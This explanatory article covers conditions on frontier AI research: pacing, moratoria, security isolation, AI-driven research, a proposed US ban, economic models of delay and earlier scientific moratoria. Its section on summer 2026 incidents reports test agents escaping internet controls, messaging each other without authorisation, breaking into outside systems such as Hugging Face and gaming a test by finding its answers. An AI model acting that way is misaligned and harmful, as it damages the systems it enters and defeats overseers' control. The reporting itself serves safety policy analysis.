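# Conditions for continuing advanced AI research: self-restraint, security measures and ethical principles

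## What a condition on AI research is and who can set one

A condition on AI research is a requirement a developer must meet before a specified piece of research, training or use can proceed. In medicine, for example, a company may not test a new compound on people until it has shown a regulator the results of earlier tests. In AI, the most important conditions apply to frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best known in the United States.

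Most of these conditions are voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Only a few governments had begun to write such practices into law. In the summer of 2026, news came out that AI agents (models that plan and use software tools with little supervision) had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By September the heads of rival firms were publicly asking for a slower pace.

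### How developers make and use a frontier model

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of learned numbers called model weights. During training, the model processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The table shows the stages of the work from first idea to public use.

| Stage | What the developer does | What a condition can require here |
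|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff choose ideas, write code and run small experiments, increasingly with AI help | Leaving a line of work alone, or limiting how much of it AI systems do |
| Training | Pre-training feeds the model huge amounts of data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; post-training then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones | Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data; holding back a large run until smaller ones have given evidence of safe behaviour |
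| Testing | Staff and outside partners measure what the model can do, often with its safeguards reduced | Sealing off the test environment and monitoring it live |
| Internal use | The company's own staff run the model, including for research on the next one | A waiting period before the model may help improve later models; monitoring of agents |
| Release | Customers get access through a website or a software connection, or anyone may download the weights | Safeguards against misuse; extra caution over downloads, which nobody can recall |

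The stages overlap, since developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders see little of internal use. A condition therefore has to name the activity it covers, and it stops only that activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example. On 7 August the company put extra security restrictions on Astra, a model then in development. The company analysed jobs that used reinforcement learning, the part of post-training based on rewards and penalties. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class work in those jobs fell by 59.2%. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction held back Astra but left the total amount of such training almost unchanged.

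### Three kinds of condition

Self-restraint means not doing something, or doing it later. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold because, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first wanted more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs and evaluations. This kind of restraint is often called pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium goes further and stops a defined kind of research for an agreed time.

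Security measures protect models from theft and keep experiments contained. In the same weeks, OpenAI required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra, because early evidence suggested that the model's hacking ability might have reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A significant number of Astra jobs stood idle until engineers had moved them into the new environments. A security measure can therefore delay work as long as deliberate restraint does. Unlike restraint, though, a security delay ends once the isolation is strong enough, even if nobody has learned anything new about the model.

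Ethical principles are rules about which work is acceptable, and they can exclude a project even if it is safe and secure. The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017 at a conference held by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, include a call to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. If a laboratory makes that principle a condition of its research, someone has to check each proposed project against it, and a weapons contract would fail the check. A laboratory that has only endorsed the principle could still sign the contract.

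That gap separates a condition from a statement of intent. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to respond to any "unacceptable safety risk", by slowing or stopping development if necessary. The promise may well be sincere, but it includes no measurement and no designated decision-maker, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken it. A much more modest OpenAI rule is easier to check. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

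Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, offers a test for telling the two apart: a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". OpenAI's alarm rule names a trigger and a decision-maker, but the company wrote later in August that it was still clarifying its rules on who may approve a restart. Anthropic's own pledge in the same essay meets the test less well. The company "expects" that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, but the systems for verifying that do not yet exist.

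Pacing can be a condition or only an intention, depending on whether anyone has written down the safety bar that companies must meet. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, with no fixed length of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her remark, adds that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time.

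Who sets a condition matters a great deal, because even a real condition lasts only as long as whoever set it wants to keep it. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 when it revised its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

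### Who can set one

Five kinds of actor can, and their reach differs a great deal.

- A researcher can refuse a task or resign. This takes nobody's permission, but it withdraws one person's labour, and the employer may find someone else. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies chose a joint petition instead, asking Washington to back an international way of slowing development.
- A company controls every stage in the table and can act within hours. It can also bind its partners. After the summer's incidents Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to set practices for isolation and monitoring.
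- A group of companies can accept the same limit together, which removes some of the fear of losing ground. Competition law complicates such agreements, and some of them would need government support.
- A funder can release money in stages, each one against proof that the recipient has met a requirement. Firms that rent out computing power hold a similar lever, because some developers train on hardware they do not own.
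- A state can bind the unwilling, which none of the others can do. Its law is slow to write, and a rival abroad may ignore it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, orders his plan by who has to act. He starts with a step that one company can take alone, giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Next come common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The steps also get harder. A single company can adopt a condition immediately, but competition may make it hard to keep. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it.

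### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its complete form, a model would design and train its successor without human help, the successor would do the same, and the speed of progress would depend mainly on available computing power. No company has reported achieving this. Partial forms exist, and two developers have published figures on them.

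Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since the amount of code is a crude measure.

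*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. The exact figure is poorly supported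 because the company's own model graded its contribution, but the rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months is harder to explain by generous grading.

OpenAI gives a similar account. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, people at the company still set the priorities and decide whether to enlarge, pause or deploy a system.

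In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University calls AI-written code helpful but "not a great leap" in substance, and sees no chance of a slowdown. The article also notes that Anthropic issued its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The criticism is convincing about the code figures but less so about an experiment Anthropic ran in April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

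If models do a large part of the research, capability grows during internal use, so a condition that applies only at release takes effect after the model has already helped to build the next one. Human reviewers also fall behind. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, so a condition that relies on people reading everything will either slow the work sharply or become a formality.

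### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exchanged messages without authorisation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had directed them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. The agents were trying to score well on the test, largely by finding its answers. The company's monitoring of model reasoning did not cover these tests. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response did not learn what those signs meant. OpenAI first called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted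 in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), and later a "warning shot".

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, so the models did not have to break out of it. Their instructions had told them it was offline. Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A month later, after the UK AI Security Institute had reported a further case from its own tests, Anthropic's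 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged both poor operational security and a willingness in the models to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic, too, paused some tests and training.

The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Whether or not he is right, conditions on release alone would have prevented none of these intrusions, because they all happened during testing. The models at OpenAI and Anthropic were running without the full safeguards that the companies apply to released products.

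### Timeline

- January 2017: Researchers agree the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which asks for strict controls on self-improving AI.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause training if capabilities outrun its control.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to slow or pause, a first among frontier developers by the count in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
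- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is on hold.
- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei publishes the pacing plan, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI voice agreement within a day.
- 17 September 2026: Anthropic publishes its estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, as Campbell reported that day.

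## Deciding whether to attach conditions at all

AI research without conditions could lead to a careless step that does irreparable damage, but conditions delay useful technology and may leave it to a less careful developer. Much of the dispute is about how large these losses are. The rest is about whose losses count and who decides.

### The case for conditions

The main complaint of Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is that AI companies impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 release from his office, Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and says the public must determine it. A condition that a company writes for itself does not meet this objection, because the company still chooses how much risk everyone else runs.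 According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat sponsoring a bill with Sanders, similarly told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

One reply to the argument from consent is that nobody has agreed to wait, either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from its early arrival and the least time to wait. This weakens consent as an argument for a long stop, but it doesn't support letting companies settle the matter themselves, since any pace they choose would leave some people worse off.

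A second argument is that some errors cannot be undone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's pacing plan, as Häggström first read it, would slow the car to about 50 km/h, but Häggström wants it stopped. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever their competitors do. AI safety writers call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

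Bostrom argues that there is no safe place to stop. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future), such as the danger from engineered organisms. Delaying it therefore lowers the total risk only if AI's own share is large.

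Häggström and Amodei may disagree less about principle than they seem to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström thinks the present course will probably lead to catastrophe, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Even someone who shared Häggström's estimate would have to ask whether one company's stopping would delay anything if its rivals carried on.

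The third argument, that safety work needs time, is Amodei's own. In his first essay on pacing, he says that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compares studying them for those dangers to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and researchers can study it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

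This argument is persuasive for alignment research, which needs a model that misbehaves, but weaker for other work that a pause in 2023 could have allowed time for. For example, engineers did not need a more capable model to learn how to seal off a test environment like the one behind Anthropic's incidents. Legislators and evaluators could also have used the time.

### The case against

Delay postpones benefits even if nothing goes wrong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, called the Sanders–Casar proposal "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. However, a condition on the next model leaves the existing ones in use, so people would miss only what the next model would have added. Some people who expect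 large benefits, such as Amodei, still want to slow down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Amodei is also the best-placed defender of the claim that a careful developer loses influence if it holds back too much. He describes a "race to the top", in which one firm's good practice puts pressure on the others. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The effect is strongest if the careful company is in the lead.

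He concedes that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field. The evidence for the mechanism is mostly his own recollection, and his company profits from the conclusion. A board that relies on this argument will also favour conditions light enough to keep the company in front, and almost any condition that burdens the company will look too heavy by that standard. How much of a burden a company can bear without falling behind depends on how its rivals respond.

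Another suspicion is that conditions protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a firm or industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state legislation that, in his view, was hurting start-ups. The cost of meeting conditions does fall hardest on small companies, because a team of evaluators or a secure data centre costs about the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million.

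Size thresholds answer part of the charge, because they exempt start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but they do not help a newcomer that wants to train its own frontier model. Anthropic can also point out that it accepted embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, before anyone required its rivals to do so. That decision burdens Anthropic but not start-ups. In the same essay, though, Amodei asked governments to require this step of other frontier companies, and a large firm can bear it more easily than a small one. Anyone judging a proposed condition can ask whether it would burden its proposer at least as much, relative to size, as it would burden smaller competitors.

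Finally, the time gained may be wasted. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Box-ticking may replace real safety work. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. These are reasons to say in advance how the time will be used. A developer that asks for six months without naming the experiments it will run cannot answer Amodei's 2023 question.

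### An illustration: when does a year's delay pay?

A simple calculation puts the main arguments on one scale. Its risk figures are invented for illustration, but its death rate is real. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.76%, die each year.

Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented a share x of those deaths, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.76% × x of them. A catastrophe that kills everyone would cost 100%, so each percentage point taken off its probability saves, on average, 1% of everybody. The delay pays if

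reduction in the chance of catastrophe > 0.76% × x

If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, a year of safety work would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.38 percentage points. A reduction from 10% to 9.5% would be enough, but a reduction to 9.7% would be too small.

Delay may also let a less careful rival take the lead. That possibility comes off the benefit:

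reduction in the chance of catastrophe − (chance that the rival takes the lead × risk that this adds) > 0.76% × x

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (x) | Chance that a rival takes the lead | Risk the rival adds | Reduction a year's delay must bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | 0.76 points |
| 50% | 0 | – | 0.38 points |
| 10% | 0 | – | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 20% | 2 points | 0.78 points |
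| 50% | 50% | 5 points | 2.88 points |
| 10% | 50% | 5 points | 2.58 points |

The argument from delayed cures can raise the threshold by at most 0.76 points, because AI cannot prevent more deaths than occur. The argument from rivals has no such limit, and in the last two rows it accounts for nearly all of the threshold. A condition that binds all the leading developers is therefore much easier to justify than the same condition on one of them.

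The other assumptions move the answer too.

- Medicine reaches patients slowly, and it is tempting to set x low for that reason. But if the delay pushes every later treatment back by a year, the loss is a full year of the deaths that AI would prevent once those treatments are in general use.
- Counting future people lowers the bar a great deal. If ten people would one day be born for each person now alive, extinction costs eleven times as much and the threshold without a rival falls to 0.07% × x.
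- A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would raise the bar tenfold, since each point of reduced risk would save only a tenth as many lives.
- The first year of safety work probably achieves more than the fifth, while each year costs about the same in lives. A delay that pays now may stop paying later, so somebody has to repeat the calculation.

### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see which assumptions matter.

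In this model, society should keep using the AI until the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the limit is 10, so it makes sense to use the AI for a while. With a 2% risk, society should stop at once because the ratio is already above the limit of 5.

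How long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The best choice in the model is then to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much income grows. The best choice is then to run the AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

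In the second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
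|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction, but longer life is a strong reason. Jones explains that lower mortality and the risk of extinction come "in the same units". Both affect whether people stay alive, and the value of staying alive does not shrink as people get richer.

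Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI does not lengthen life, but raises it if AI does. For γ of 2 in the infinite-consumption case, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, because a larger future is at stake. With longer lives, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer.

Jones reached that last figure by comparing using AI with never using it, so it is no argument against a year's delay, which would only postpone the longer lives. He notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his calculations apply once safety work can no longer do so. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, so their limits would be lower. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential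 Risk’* (2024) extended the model to decisions about pausing. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code, and the new version shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

### Bostrom: how long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom counts only the years of life of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In a choice between launching now and never launching, launching gives more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 40 years is about 3% of 1,400. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

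Few people face that choice, and Bostrom goes on to ask about timing. He supposes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying of other causes. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk at the start and r the rate at which it declines. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay at all. The formula gives these results:

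| Risk at the start | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting does little good if safety work achieves almost nothing, and the wait can be short if safety work goes very fast. A long delay makes sense only if safety work progresses at a rate between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

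The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. Bostrom derives it from 40 years of remaining life, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die in a given year. For short delays, the actual rate is more accurate. Using 0.76% in the formula, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a reader could accept all of Bostrom's ethics and conclude that a much longer wait is justified than he does.

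In his more detailed model, researchers learn most once they have the finished system. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that point, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. Under many settings, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says any such lead is currently a few months.

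In one version of the model, the risk is unknown at the outset and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and tests give imperfect evidence about it. The best policy is then to make the launch conditional on the test results, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. A fixed delay would treat safe and dangerous systems alike. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

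All of this leaves out people not yet born. In a note to an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but put it off because the text was already so long. That analysis would almost certainly favour more waiting. Häggström called the paper's position "abhorrent" in an earlier post. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's account implies that older people should generally be more impatient, but that assumes people agree about the risk.

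### What researchers and the public prefer

Whether to attach conditions depends heavily on values and guesses, and AI researchers disagree about how fast the field should move. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The question told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about rivals getting ahead.

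The American public looks more cautious. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 US adults. Given two options, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The wording favors the first option because it names what the rules protect but doesn't mention delayed cures or foreign competitors. The question was also about rules, so the results don't measure support for a halt. Both surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

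### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is the most far-reaching condition now before the US Congress. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most areas, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also impose an immediate, temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

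After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

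Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

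The drafting has drawn sharper criticism. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said, when they introduced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the permanent ban would cover systems already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and predictably hostile to new regulation, but its point about the definition is valid. It also objects that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

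The rule for ending the pause has a different weakness, which is that it depends on an agency's staffing and rule-making and not on evidence about the safety of any model. A president or a Congress could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department half empty, which is one of the failures Bostrom warns about. However, the bill would hold back every American developer at once, so the break-even calculation would include only the risk from foreign rivals, not domestic ones. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them.

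Amodei proposes a less restrictive law. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and a way to pace frontier development. Casar, too, has since prioritized a narrower measure. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against RSI and suggested that some Republicans might support it. He had posted "Ban RSI" a day after the evaluator METR published an estimate of progress at Anthropic. According to Reason's account of the estimate, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

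When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. To write a narrow law, legislators would have to decide how much of the research an AI system may do, and whether the share that Claude already leads at Anthropic is too much.

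## Learning from earlier moratoria in science

Casar's problem of saying exactly which research must stop is an old one. Nuclear physicists, molecular biologists, influenza researchers and geneticists have all tried to hold back part of their work. Every laboratory seems to have complied with the molecular biologists' moratorium in 1974. A refusal from Paris was enough to end the nuclear physicists' plan in 1939, and in 2018 a researcher in Shenzhen broke the rule against editing the genes of future children.

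### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions for years before news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

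Szilard wanted to stop publication but not research. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until they were sure no harm would follow. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. His colleague Enrico Fermi at first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to accept the majority's wish. By early April Szilard's circle had won over two leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but also agreed to cooperate.

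That left Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which had already published that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled them the proposal. The team replied that it was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards Joliot-Curie decided to publish. He and his colleagues believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also led them to think that Americans had already announced similar results. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

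The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

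In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen the work's connection with fission. Protests against the publication helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement. Official wartime secrecy later replaced this arrangement.

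By then German troops were overrunning France, which made the danger hard to deny. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree. But the committee restrained only publication, and American research continued and led to the bomb. Similarly, an AI developer does not slow its own research by keeping its methods secret.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

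In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They usually multiplied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked researchers throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

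- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

For experiments with other animal DNA, the signatories asked only for careful thought. They wanted the pause to last until biologists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Time's *Doomsday* observes that scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939.

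Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Full compliance is hard to prove because no inspectors visited the laboratories. Still, a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little, because publishing the result would have revealed the breach.

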